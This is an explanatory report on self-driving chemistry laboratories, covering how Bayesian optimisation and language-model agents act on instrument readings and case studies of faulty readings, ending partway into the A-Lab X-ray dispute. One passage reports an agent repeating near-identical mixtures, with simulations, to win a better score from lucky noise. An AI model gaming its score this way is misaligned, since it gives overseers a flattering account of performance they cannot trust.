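# How autonomous laboratory agents misread instruments, and when an anomaly should stop the work

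## How a self-driving laboratory turns a signal into a decision

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and machines carry it out. Chemists and materials scientists mostly use these laboratories to search for good conditions, such as the temperature and catalyst that give the most product, or the mixture with a desired property. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot system for early drug discovery that used each round of results to pick the next compounds to test. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a typical installation today: automated instruments, AI that plans the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the machines and stores the data.

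Researchers call the arrangement a closed loop because the result of each experiment informs the choice of the next. King divides the cycle into seven steps: the system represents current knowledge, selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol, runs the protocol, collects and analyses the data, updates its model, and starts again. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that "closed" often doesn't cover restocking and maintenance, which people still do.

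*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the robot maker Trilobio, describes a small working example, a robot that mixes food dyes. The robot dispenses red, yellow and blue dye and water into a well, always 250 microlitres in total. An optical reader measures how strongly the mixture absorbs light at three wavelengths, and software then picks the next mixture to get closer to a target. Each cycle took about four and a half minutes. The six campaigns each ran for 48 cycles, or roughly four hours, without human intervention.

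### From a detector signal to a yield

The planning software in such a loop works only from readings. A reading is the value or pattern that the control software takes from an instrument, after any processing. The amount of processing between the sample and the reading is easiest to see with a chromatogram, one of the most common measurements in chemistry.

A robot might run a reaction at 70 °C and then need to measure how much product it made. A pump pushes a little of the mixture through a column, a tube packed with material that holds back some substances more than others, so product, leftover starting material and solvent come out at different times. A detector at the far end measures, many times a second, how much ultraviolet light the liquid absorbs. A plot of this signal against time is called a chromatogram. It has a nearly flat baseline with a hump, or peak, wherever a substance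 comes out. The time of a peak helps identify the substance, and the area under it shows how much came through.

Software finds where each peak begins and ends, draws a baseline beneath it and adds up the signal above that line. The area has no useful unit of its own, so chemists add a known amount of another substance, an internal standard, and compare the two peaks. The automated laboratory in *Chemist-X* (2023) works in this way. In symbols,

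C(product) = [A(product) ÷ A(standard)] × C(standard) ÷ R

where C is a concentration, A a peak area, and R a factor, measured beforehand, for how much more strongly the detector responds to the product than to the same concentration of the standard. With areas of 1,800 and 1,000, a standard at 10 millimoles per litre and R = 1.5, the product comes to 12 millimoles per litre. If complete conversion would have given 20, the yield is 60 per cent.

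The planner often receives only that last number. In one chemistry loop run with *NIMO* (2026), a software platform for materials exploration, a program parses the chromatography results into yields and selectivities, an optimiser proposes new conditions, and a synthesis robot runs the reactions under those conditions.

### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

Lee and colleagues call Bayesian optimisation the most widely adopted planning method in these laboratories. It fits a probabilistic model, called the surrogate model, to past results. For each untried condition, this model gives a prediction and an uncertainty. A formula called the acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the robot tests the condition with the highest score. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that computing the score takes very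 few resources compared with running a real experiment. The computer can therefore compare many candidates before the laboratory uses material on one. Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues write in *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (2026) that the cycle ends when the experiments run out, a result passes a threshold the user has set, or the model's uncertainty has fallen far enough.

A toy case with three data points shows the mechanism. The laboratory can set the temperature in steps of 10 °C from 40 to 120 °C, and it has measured yields of 20 per cent at 40 °C, 60 per cent at 70 °C and 40 per cent at 100 °C. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, the usual choice in chemistry. Its prior has a mean yield of 40 per cent at every temperature and a standard deviation of 20 points. The model assumes that nearby temperatures give similar yields, with a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²) between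 two temperatures d degrees apart, where ℓ = 20 °C. It also assumes that the measurements have no error. The score is the predicted yield plus twice its standard deviation. The last two columns show what happens if the software records the 70 °C result as zero.

| Candidate | Uncertainty (points) | Predicted yield, true data | Score, true data | Predicted yield, false zero | Score, false zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
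| 60 °C | 6.0 | 49 | 61 | 1 | 13 |
| 80 °C | 6.0 | 59 | 71 | 10 | 22 |
| 90 °C | 6.3 | 50 | 62 | 26 | 39 |
| 110 °C | 8.8 | 35 | 53 | 46 | 64 |
| 120 °C | 15.5 | 35 | 66 | 47 | 78 |

With the true data, the next experiment is at 80 °C, close to the best result so far. The second choice is 120 °C, where the predicted result is mediocre and the score is high only because nothing has been measured nearby. The scoring balances exploiting conditions that look good with exploring unknown ones.

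With the false zero, the next experiment goes to 120 °C, and conditions near the best known one drop to the bottom of the table. The uncertainty column is the same for the false zero and the true sixty because, in a Gaussian process with fixed settings, uncertainty depends on where the measurements lie, not on their values. Practical software usually re-estimates its settings as data arrive, and Desimpel and colleagues count the option of a separate noise term among the method's strengths. A noise term suits scatter of a few points, but an error of sixty points either bends the curve or makes the model treat all its data as less reliable than they are.

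### What a language-model agent adds

Standard Bayesian optimisation relies on a fixed workflow, a clear set of adjustable parameters and a measurable objective, as Torresi and Friederich note in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025). An agent, meaning a program built on a language model that plans, calls tools and acts on their results over many steps, can change any of these during a campaign. In the system described in *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary program runs the repetitive optimisation loop and returns control to the agent when something needs interpretation. The agent can then rewrite the campaign code, alter the range of conditions, open the raw instrument files or propose an experiment itself.

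Qin and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a language model, Claude Opus 5. The model received only unnamed inputs and outputs, wrote its own analysis code, fitted several kinds of curve and checked the data for drift. It matched the three target spectra within 10, 23 and 11 experiments. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for two of them and failed to match the third in 48. The size of the gap is uncertain because each method ran only once per target, and the Bayesian optimiser began with 12 random mixtures while the agent began with five well-placed ones.

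Near the end, after concluding that the remaining error was noise, the agent repeated near-identical mixtures to get a better score from a lucky reading. In one campaign, it ran simulations to work out how best to do this. An agent's ability to recognise noise should help it check its results, but this agent used it to improve its score.

### Five places where a reading goes wrong

The reaction at 70 °C, with its true yield of 60 per cent, can reach the optimiser as some other number by five routes.

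A reported yield of zero may be due to an instrument fault. If the heater around the column fails overnight, for example, every substance comes out late, and the product's peak falls outside the time window the software searches.

The robot may mishandle the sample. If it dispenses a double dose of internal standard, the ratio of the two peak areas halves and a result of 60 per cent becomes 30, even though the instrument is working correctly and the chromatogram looks clean. The settings that control how the sample is drawn and injected can also change a peak on their own. *Olympus* (2020), a collection of test problems for experiment-planning software, includes a dataset of peak areas from 1,386 runs of an automated chromatograph under different values of six settings, such as sample-loop volume, draw rate and waiting time.

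If a small by-product comes out just after the main product, the processing software may wrongly draw one baseline under both peaks, so that their combined area gives 75 per cent instead of 60. The extra 15 points are an artefact, a feature of the data caused by the measurement method rather than the sample.

Interpretation can fail even when every peak area is correct, because a peak can be misidentified. In the screening work behind *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026), the chemists tagged peaks with labels such as "solvent" or "ignore peak", and the calculation of the product's share excluded those peaks. If a new product comes out where a catalyst fragment usually does, and the software tags it "ignore peak", the calculated yield is zero. *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024)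 distinguishes interpretation, which draws on knowledge of the particular field or experiment, from data analysis, which runs algorithms that need no context. The dye robot offers a mild case of failed interpretation. For one target, the two optimisers arrived at visibly different colours, but the mixtures had absorbances too similar at the three measured wavelengths to distinguish them, even though the readings were sound.

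Finally, the program may record the result in a way that misleads the optimiser. If the chromatograph's software crashes and produces no chromatogram, for example, the control script may enter a fallback value of 0 because the database requires a number. The surrogate model is then fitted as if the reaction had gone very badly. Müller and colleagues had this problem in a campaign to tune the contact angle of a droplet.

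A yield of zero could therefore mean a bad reaction or any of several failures, and telling them apart takes evidence from earlier steps in the chain. The first run of a five-day flow-chemistry campaign by Müller and colleagues returned a yield of exactly zero, and the platform marked the analysis as passed. When the operator asked about it, the agent fetched the raw spectrum and confirmed that the instrument had made the intended 32 scans. It found a strong signal from another fluorine compound but only baseline where the product should have been, and concluded that the zero was real.

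### Why an unattended loop spreads an error

A chemist at the bench who gets a zero where 60 was likely will probably look at the trace, see the late peak and inject the sample again, so the error affects only one line in a notebook. One respondent to the survey by Hung and colleagues opposed automating analysis for this reason, saying that processing data step by step reveals irregularities "that do not appear in the fully processed dataset".

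In an unattended loop, each reading goes straight into the model that selects the next experiment. At the dye robot's pace, a false value at the tenth experiment would mean that 38 later choices, all made within about three hours, were partly based on it. A falsely high reading leads to more experiments nearby, and accurate measurements there will lower the estimate. But a falsely low reading sends the search elsewhere, so the measurements that would expose the error may never be made. If the fault persists, as a failed column heater does, later readings share the error, so their agreement doesn't show that they are correct.

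### Five responses to a strange reading

An anomaly is a reading or event that differs from what the model of normal operation predicts, whatever its cause. The system can respond in five ways.

The system can continue, with or without the suspect value in the data. It can repeat the measurement, which can catch a passing fault, such as an air bubble, but a lasting fault will recur. To detect a lasting fault, the laboratory needs a control sample with a known answer. Canty and colleagues argue that any self-driving laboratory requires routine testing and control experiments. The system can also pause, keeping the experiment and its data so that work can resume, or abort, which ends the experiment permanently. Whether it pauses or aborts, it must bring the equipment to a safe state, and a reaction that gives off heat may need continued cooling and stirring. Finally, the system can escalate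 by giving a person the decision and the evidence needed to make it.

A laboratory can combine these responses. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the software retried or paused when a run failed before analysis. It was also set to halt after five zero-yield or no-peak results in a row, on the reasoning that such a streak points to a problem with the instrument rather than the chemistry. When the agent and operator investigated the first zero-yield result, the experiments continued while they discussed the spectrum. The right response depends largely on how much would be lost by stopping compared with continuing.

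### Levels of autonomy

Several authors have graded laboratories by how much they leave to machines, usually from 0 to 5, as in the scale for driverless cars. King places closed-loop work at level 3, where the system selects, runs and analyses experiments, but people set the question and the range of allowed actions. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, reserves the name "self-driving laboratory" for level 5, so a level number means little unless the scale is named.

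The scales are more useful for specifying what a system must do when something goes wrong. At Le Houx's level 1, a script keeps running even if the sample degrades or the X-ray beam fluctuates. At level 3, the system must return control to a human when the data fall outside its model's confidence bounds. On a five-step scale reported by SCI, the Society of Chemical Industry, robots at the fourth step must react to unusual conditions on their own, and one of the researchers behind the scale judged that no laboratory had reached that step. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review, holds that a system can have human monitoring and an emergency stop and still rate as highly autonomous, but not if a human must approve each routine experiment beforehand. King adds that autonomy should be reported separately from reliability, since a highly autonomous system may still produce incorrect work.

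## What reports from real campaigns record

The droplet campaign that went wrong because of a fallback value is unusually well documented. Möller and colleagues published the settings, the sequence of experiments and the repair in *La Agente Óptima*. They ran it on RAISE, a platform that mixes liquids, places a droplet of each mixture on a surface and photographs it against a backlight. Software traces the droplet's outline and measures the contact angle, the angle at which the edge of the liquid meets the surface. A liquid that spreads out has a low angle. An angle of 180°, the theoretical maximum, would mean that the liquid didn't wet the surface at all.

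### A failed measurement entered as 180°

The operator asked the agent for a mixture of water, ethanol and sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS, a detergent) with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°. Ethanol could make up 0 to 60 per cent of the volume. A second model, working under the agent, wrote the control program, which entered 180° whenever an evaluation failed.

After four experiments the best angle was 70.3°, from a mixture with no ethanol. The operator approved ten more. One of them called for 60 per cent ethanol, which the platform could not mix from its stock solutions, so it rejected the recipe and the program recorded 180°. All eight suggestions after that stayed below 20 per cent ethanol, and none improved on 70.3°.

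The operator then told the agent about the mixing limit of about 50 per cent ethanol. The second model lowered the upper bound and started a new campaign from the 13 real measurements, leaving out the false one. Within two experiments the search had moved to 32 per cent ethanol, which gave an angle of 68.6°. But the rule that had produced the false value was still in the program. During the next five experiments, the platform twice returned the message "contact angle measurement failed, retry experiment" instead of an angle. Both recipes had 30 to 36 per cent ethanol, close to the best result so far. The program entered 180° both times instead of retrying.

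The experimentalist traced these two failures to the backlight, which had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, so the software could no longer find the outline reliably. Nobody told the agent during the campaign.

### How a false 180° bends the surrogate model

Suppose, in a simplified case with one ingredient, that the laboratory has measured 71° at 0 per cent ethanol and 73° at 20 per cent. The surrogate is a Gaussian process like the one in the temperature example, with a length scale ℓ of 20 percentage points, a prior mean of 72° and a prior standard deviation of 5°. Both results are above the 65° target, so the planner looks for lower angles. It calculates an optimistic angle for each recipe, the prediction minus twice its standard deviation, and tests the recipe with the lowest one. The last two columns show what happens after the program adds a false 180° at 60 per cent.

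| Ethanol | Predicted angle, real data | Optimistic angle, real data | Predicted angle, with false 180° | Optimistic angle, with false 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72° | 70° | 68° | 66° |
| 30% | 73° | 70° | 93° | 90° |
| 40% | 73° | 66° | 128° | 123° |
| 50% | 73° | 63° | 164° | 159° |

With the real data, the planner selects 50 per cent. The predicted angle there is no better than elsewhere, but no nearby point has been measured, so a low angle remains possible.

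The false value raises the model's predictions around it, most strongly where the correlation is highest (0.88 at 50 per cent ethanol, but only 0.32 at 30 per cent). It also lowers the uncertainty at 50 per cent from 4.6° to 2.0°, since the model now has a data point close by. The curve dips on the far side, because a smooth curve that comes down steeply from 180° overshoots a little before it levels out. The model now predicts 68° at 10 per cent ethanol, lower than anything the laboratory has measured. The planner therefore has a reason to avoid high ethanol and a spurious reason to prefer low ethanol.

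The real campaign had two ingredients and used a different correlation formula, so its numbers would not match these. Still, one would expect a model distorted in this way to produce suggestions like the eight below 20 per cent, and Möller and colleagues also attribute them to the false value. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and the ethanol limit changed at the same time as the data.

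Rescaling can add to the damage, because optimisation software commonly converts results to mean zero and standard deviation one before fitting the model. With 13 readings near 72° and one of 180°, the standard deviation is about 28°. A real difference of 2° between two recipes then shrinks to 0.07 units and has almost no effect on the fit.

The two later failures were in a worse place than the first because their recipes were within a few percentage points of one with a true reading of 68.6°. A model can fit both the true and false readings only with a curve that climbs more than 100° over a tiny change in the recipe. Otherwise it has to assume so much noise that the two readings average out at about 124°. Either way, the most promising region looks bad or unpredictable.

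Penalties do not always mislead. In a computer-only search for porous materials, the same group's program gave a score of zero to combinations of building blocks that could never fit together. Only one of the first nine candidates could be built, compared with 14 of the 21 that the optimiser chose next. The 60 per cent recipe was also permanently impossible, but the program recorded this as an extreme contact angle, which skewed the model's predictions for recipes the robot could make. The penalties for the two recipes that failed because of the backlight contained no information about the liquid.

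### What the agent repaired and what it missed

The agent found the recording error when it reviewed the results between runs. It proposed treating a failed measurement as missing data, and the operator approved a third campaign that began with the 18 real measurements. If the platform returned no angle, the program would now retry the recipe up to twice, then drop it without giving the optimiser a number. All five experiments in this campaign worked the first time, so the new rule was never used.

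This was a useful diagnosis, but the fault lay in a program written by the agent's own assistant, and the agent had already lost eight experiments to the first false value. The agent could find this error from the list of results alone, but it could not have found the shifted backlight that way, because it saw a failed measurement only as a missing number. Möller and colleagues conclude that agents need access to camera frames and the state of the equipment.

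The missing information still affected the agent's choice of experiment after the repair, even though the false angles were gone from the data. For one last experiment, the agent chose 50 per cent ethanol with a moderate amount of SDS, avoiding the high-SDS mixtures where two measurements had failed. It was still treating those failures as a property of the liquid, but they had nothing to do with SDS if the backlight caused them.

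The last experiment gave 67.8°, the best result of the session, though still outside the target range. It is unclear whether the repair led to a better mixture. Three measurements of one mixture, made at different points in the session, gave 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°, a spread of 2.2°. The last two improvements, from 70.3° to 68.6° and then to 67.8°, were each smaller than that spread. The false values visibly changed where the search went, which is stronger evidence of their effect than the differences in measured angle.

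A measurement on this platform takes about a minute, so an immediate retry would have caused little delay. After a second failure, a person with access to the camera image could have looked for the cause while the search was still near the best recipes.

### A zero that was probably real

The flow-chemistry campaign ran on RoboChem-Flex, a robot that pumps small portions of reaction mixture through an illuminated reactor. In this campaign, it measured yield by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), detecting radio signals from fluorine atoms in a strong magnetic field. Each fluorine compound gives peaks at characteristic positions, measured in parts per million (ppm), and the product's peak should appear within 3 ppm of −58 ppm.

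A setup error almost caused false zeros before the first valid run. The agent's program did not specify an NMR protocol, so the platform used a default that the operator recognised as a hydrogen measurement. A hydrogen spectrum would have shown nothing at −58 ppm, however well the reaction had worked. The agent had noticed the default and suggested checking it after the first result. An error message stopped the run because the default protocol did not accept an acquisition time of 1.64 seconds. The agent changed the time to 1.6 seconds, which would have cleared the error but left the wrong protocol in place. The operator spotted the real problem, had the fluorine protocol added and told the agent to restore the original time.

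The next run, the first with the correct protocol, produced the zero yield that the agent checked against the raw spectrum and judged real. The operator had earlier described this pattern, a zero yield that passes the analysis, to the agent as an example of a wrong result. The agent's monitoring program flagged the result, and the operator asked, one step at a time, whether the agent could open the spectrum, download it and interpret it.

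The instrument file showed that the fluorine protocol had run this time. The largest peak, at −76.5 ppm, probably came from a compound related to one of the reagents, but the agent left its identity for a chemist to confirm. The strongest signal in the range where the product was expected was 3.7 per cent as high as that peak and looked like noise.

The protocol record rules out the earlier mistake, and the large fluorine peak shows that a sample containing reagents reached the instrument. But the same spectrum could have come from a reaction that wasn't run as intended, for instance because the lamp stayed off or the robot left out the catalyst. Only a repeat or a control reaction could have excluded such a fault.

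The agent was less careful with the last of the 20 planned experiments, which also gave exactly zero. The program recorded the value because the analysis had passed, and in its report on the run, the agent called the zero apparently genuine without mentioning the raw spectrum.

True zero yields are common in this chemistry. Möller and colleagues compare the agent's campaign, which had two zero yields in 23 experiments, with an earlier campaign directed by people, which had 27 in 50. A laboratory that treated every zero as an instrument fault would have stopped often and discarded information about which conditions fail. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review that covers autonomous laboratories, warns against this. It distinguishes a valid negative result, in which checks on the execution and measurement support the finding, from an operational failure such as a blocked line.

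### Plausible yields that were wrong

The same campaign produced false readings that looked much less suspicious than a zero. The platform rejects a spectrum if the product's peak is wider than 0.2 ppm. It rejected spectra from three runs for this reason, although each run still had a believable yield.

| Conditions | Attempt | Calculated yield | Peak width | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
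| Experiment 17 | First | 25.0% | 0.33 ppm | Failed |
| Experiment 17 | Second | 48.5% | 0.11 ppm | Passed |
| Experiment 19 | First | 27.0% | 0.28 ppm | Failed |
| Experiment 19 | Second | 25.7% | 0.22 ppm | Failed |
| Experiment 19 | Third | 45.1% | 0.11 ppm | Passed |

The agent's program sent a result to the optimiser only if it had passed the check, and paused the campaign when one failed. For experiment 17, the agent listed three options: discard the result, ask an expert to accept it, or repeat the run. The operator chose to repeat it, and the yield nearly doubled, becoming the campaign's best result up to that point. If the program had accepted the first result, the optimiser would have had a reason to leave one of its best regions.

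Experiment 19 shows that agreement between repeated measurements is not always enough to show that a value is sound. The first two attempts agreed to within 1.4 points. The agent advised against a third, arguing that it might pass by chance and that continuing would weaken the measurement policy. The operator asked for one more attempt, and it gave a narrow peak and a yield of 45.1 per cent.

The agent's concern was reasonable, because repeating a measurement until it passes can select for lucky results. That is less of a worry here because the test was based on the shape of the peak, not the size of the yield, and because both sets of conditions gave roughly half the yield whenever the peak was broad. The agent read the analysis log and traced the rejections to peak width, but it did not find out what had broadened the peaks. Until someone finds the cause, the narrow-peak values are the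 better estimates but remain uncertain.

Both pauses were minor compared with the possible harm. Each run took about an hour, and a false low value would have influenced every later choice.

### Air, dew and a plate the robot should not have lifted

Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the path to autonomy* how they built a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to find solvents in which charged battery molecules last a long time. Problems came more often from the sample's surroundings than from the instrument. The laboratory aims to measure how quickly the molecules decay in a given solvent, but oxygen also destroys them, so the effect of an air leak looks just like decay in the solvent.

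One magnetic resonance method was too slow and another was too hard to interpret automatically, so the team tried a gas chromatograph with a robotic sampler. The needle pierced the vial's rubber seal each time it took a sample, which let air in. Results varied too much from one test to the next. A canopy filled with nitrogen helped but did not stop the leak, so the team spread the measurements over many fresh vials. That took 500 injections over 50 days, from what works out to 160 vials, or about three injections each. The method tracked the decay accurately, but Robertson and colleagues judged it too expensive and wasteful for screening.

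They then used microplates, flat trays with 96 or 384 wells, and an optical reader that measures the colour of every well. The charged molecules are strongly coloured and fade as they decay. People filled the plates in a glovebox, a sealed chamber free of air, covered them with film and carried them to a reader outside. In the control samples, the colour faded from the top of the liquid downwards. A slow reaction with the solvent would have bleached the whole well evenly, so the top-down fading suggested that air was coming through the film. Without a control sample, the fading could easily have been mistaken for a sign that the molecule was unstable.

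Moving the reader into a glovebox solved that problem, but another appeared. Within two hours, solvent from the wells condensed as dew on the underside of the seal. Light reflecting inside the droplets shifted the measured spectra, an artefact the team called "rainbowing". It came and went unpredictably. Shaking the plate between readings or using less volatile solvents reduced it, while square wells made it much worse. A new data-processing method that compensated for the shift helped most. Repeating a reading immediately would not reliably have exposed the error, because the dew could still be there.

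The narrow wells also demanded precise alignment. A misaligned liquid-handling robot once lifted the microplate when it went to collect more liquid from another container. Robertson and colleagues mention this as a reminder of the importance of safety checks. An error about position differs from an error about yield because the robot's next movement can spill chemicals or break equipment before any software has analysed a result. A laboratory should stop the robot at once if a sensor shows that it is holding an object that should be on the deck.

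People found most of these faults while developing the method by hand, before software was choosing experiments, so the account cannot show how an agent would have responded. The researchers saw the layered bleaching and the dew by eye, and an agent might never learn about such things from absorbance values alone.

### A detector that could not measure the best results

A fault can also remain in a campaign for weeks because it affects only the best samples. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Liverpool that compared a language model, GPT-5.1, with a team of chemists. Both tried to find the mixtures that produce the most hydrogen under light. A mobile robot carried samples between stations in batches of 16, and a gas chromatograph measured the hydrogen.

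The chromatograph's detector saturated above a reading of about 8.75 micromoles. Additional hydrogen no longer raised the signal in proportion, and the peak visibly split. The model received only the peak areas, so the split was not in its data. Saturation makes the best mixtures look more alike than they are, and distinguishing those mixtures matters most for optimisation. Repeating a measurement does not help, because the detector underestimates the hydrogen in the same way each time.

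The split is already visible in the trace from sample 142, which would be in the ninth batch at 16 samples a batch. After the twentieth batch, the team cut the illumination from 60 minutes to 15 so that the samples would produce less hydrogen. It then told the model what had happened and suggested using the next three batches to remeasure good mixtures on the new scale.

Results from before and after the correction were not directly comparable. In batch 29 the model returned to a mixture with 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution, which had been best under the long illumination, although 1.25 millilitres had worked better under the short one. The mistake affected every remaining batch in that branch of the experiment. Yeow and colleagues blame the limited amount of text the model could take in at once and failed runs of its data-analysis tool.

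They logged eight errors by the model and classed three as major because those errors affected later experiments. Some had nothing to do with the instruments. One batch was an exact copy of the previous one. In another case, the model reported that small changes in the amount of SDS had little effect on performance, although the data showed that halving the SDS cut hydrogen production almost by half. The model took four more batches to correct this.

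The chemists also saw something that no detector reported: the mixtures changed when SDS was present. Later measurements showed that the catalyst particles had grown from mostly about 43 nanometres to a median of 7.8 micrometres. This prompted the chemists to test two similar detergents, which also worked. The researchers could have told the model about the change but chose not to so that the comparison would be fair. Its failure to account for the particles is therefore weak evidence of how it would have used a camera.

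### What the published counts can support

These reports are good evidence of how instrument faults can mislead a campaign. A shifted lamp can cause missing values, a fallback rule can turn them into false results, and a surrogate model can then steer the search away from the best region. One well-recorded case is enough to show that this happens, but it is much harder to say how often.

| Source | What the count covers | Count |
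|---|---|---|
| Möller and colleagues, contact angle | Evaluations entered as a false 180° | 3 of 27 |
| Möller and colleagues, flow chemistry | Runs rejected because of a broad peak | 3 of 26 |
| Yeow and colleagues | Liquid doses wrong by at least 0.25 ml | 13 of 4,526 |
| Yeow and colleagues | Powder doses wrong by at least 0.2 mg | 40 of 143 |
| Yeow and colleagues | Batches in the model's final run that a person had to restart after a failed analysis | 4 of 10 |

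The first two counts come to about 11 per cent, but they are too small to give a rate. If the 26 flow-chemistry runs were independent, a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 30 per cent would fit three failures. But the failures were not independent. Two of the three rejected spectra came from the same conditions about an hour apart, and the same shifted backlight caused both missing angles. Clustered faults make a short campaign look either very reliable or very unreliable, depending on when it runs.

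The dosing figures from Liverpool are much stronger, because the workflow recorded the amount dispensed for every dose in 912 experiments and nobody had to decide which errors were worth reporting. The error thresholds are also easy to interpret, since each is one full step on the grid of allowed amounts, and a dose that far off makes a different recipe. The error rate for liquids was 0.3 per cent per dose, or roughly 1.4 errors per 100 experiments, as each experiment used about five liquids. For powders, 28 per cent of doses were off by a full step or more, a difference that a single reliability figure for the whole robot would have hidden.

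The team also gave the model the measured weights along with the intended amounts. The model could then attribute a result to the mixture the robot had made, so a wrong dose still produced a usable, if unplanned, experiment. Without the measured weights, the same error would have paired a correct reading with the wrong recipe.

Most other accounts include only what their authors chose to report. Möller and colleagues set out to show what their agent could do, and a fault it diagnosed makes a good demonstration. Robertson and colleagues wrote about lessons for other laboratories, so they had reason to describe every instructive problem, but they do not say how many plates were lost to dew or leaks. Campaigns that failed early may never be published.

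General statements about how often failures occur deserve the same caution. According to the review *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), autonomy fails more often because the loop becomes unreliable in physical conditions than because the optimiser is slightly inferior. The review lists infeasible recipes, clogged dispensers, drifting instruments and ageing reagents among the most frequent problems. The cases here fit that description, but they come from the same kind of selected literature. The review recommends that shared datasets include failures and their costs as well as successes, which would let later authors count how often failures occur.

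Staged tests cannot show how often faults occur in real campaigns. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), people used a remotely controlled robot arm to recover from an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. The researchers created each fault themselves, so the study can only show how people recover. They call dropped objects and similar faults rare but serious, and they argue that current laboratories often assume nearly perfect automation.

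Every count also leaves out the faults that nobody noticed. The platform detected the broad NMR peaks because it had a limit on peak width, and the Argonne team detected the bleaching because it ran control samples. Laboratories with fewer checks will tend to report fewer faults, and a wrong reading that passes every check goes into the paper as a finding.

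## The A-Lab dispute over X-ray patterns read by software

One published finding of this kind led to a public dispute and, two years later, a correction in *Nature*. It came from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that mixes powders, bakes them and uses X-rays to identify what has formed. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray patterns and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the compounds was new.

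### How a diffraction pattern identifies a compound

A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. The atoms lie in parallel planes, and X-rays reflected from successive planes reinforce one another only at certain angles. Bragg's law gives those angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the X-ray wavelength, d the spacing between planes, and θ the angle between the beam and the planes. A powder contains a huge number of tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so one scan picks up every spacing. The result is a plot of intensity against the angle 2θ, with a peak for each spacing. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

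Chemists identify a powder by comparing its pattern with those of known compounds, many of them in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which has about 200,000 entries. Baked powders are often mixtures, and each crystalline compound in a mixture is a phase. To fit a mixture, chemists use Rietveld refinement. The software calculates a full pattern from a list of assumed phases, then adjusts their proportions, cell sizes and peak widths until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

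Rwp = √[Σ w(y_obs − y_calc)² ÷ Σ w·y_obs²]

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and w gives less weight to noisier points.

A low Rwp is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the weight w at each point is one divided by the measured count. If the model is 3 per cent off at ten points on a strong peak, each with 10,000 counts, it adds 10 × 300² ÷ 10,000 = 90 to the upper sum. If it misses a small peak that rises 100 counts above a background of 100 at two points, it adds 2 × 100² ÷ 200 = 100. The two errors add about the same amount, but the first is a slightly wrong peak shape and the second may mean that the whole model is wrong. Leeman and colleagues hold that no value of Rwp alone can show that a model is even approximately correct.

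### Why ordered and disordered forms look alike

Much of the dispute is about whether the different metals in a compound occupy separate sites or are mixed at random across the same ones. In the predicted, ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the A-Lab's targets, nickel sits at the corners of a cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. In the disordered form, each of these sites has a three-in-four chance of holding magnesium and a one-in-four chance of holding nickel.

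Along one edge of the cube, the ordered crystal has layers that are half nickel and half magnesium, alternating with layers that are all magnesium. The cube's edge is 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). With the usual copper X-rays, which have a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, Bragg's law puts a peak for this spacing at 2θ = 21.1°. At that angle, the waves from the two kinds of layer are exactly out of step, but they cancel only partly because nickel scatters more than magnesium. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition, so the waves cancel completely and there is no peak.

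The strength of such an ordering peak grows roughly with the square of the difference in electron count between the two atoms. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so the squared difference is 256. For chromium and iron, with 24 and 26, it is 4. For tin and antimony, with 50 and 51, it is only 1, so an ordinary X-ray scan can hardly distinguish an ordered arrangement of those two from a random one, however good the instrument.

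### What the A-Lab did

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, corrected version) describes how the team chose its targets. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated compounds, which the team checked against a similar database from Google DeepMind. The team looked for compounds that were absent from the ICSD and that the calculations rated as stable or nearly so. Further filters, including one for stability in air, left 146 candidates, and the team chose those with readily available ingredients.

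For each target, models trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours and ground the product. A diffractometer then scanned the product for eight minutes from 10° to 100°. If the target made up more than half of the product, the laboratory counted the synthesis as a success and stopped working on that target. Otherwise, a planning program proposed more recipes until one succeeded or it had none left to try.

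Two programs read each pattern. The first was a neural network, trained separately for each target on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that shared its elements. The simulations included distortions such as strain and impurity peaks. The software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off. It reported the phase that came up most often and used that phase's share of the runs as the confidence.

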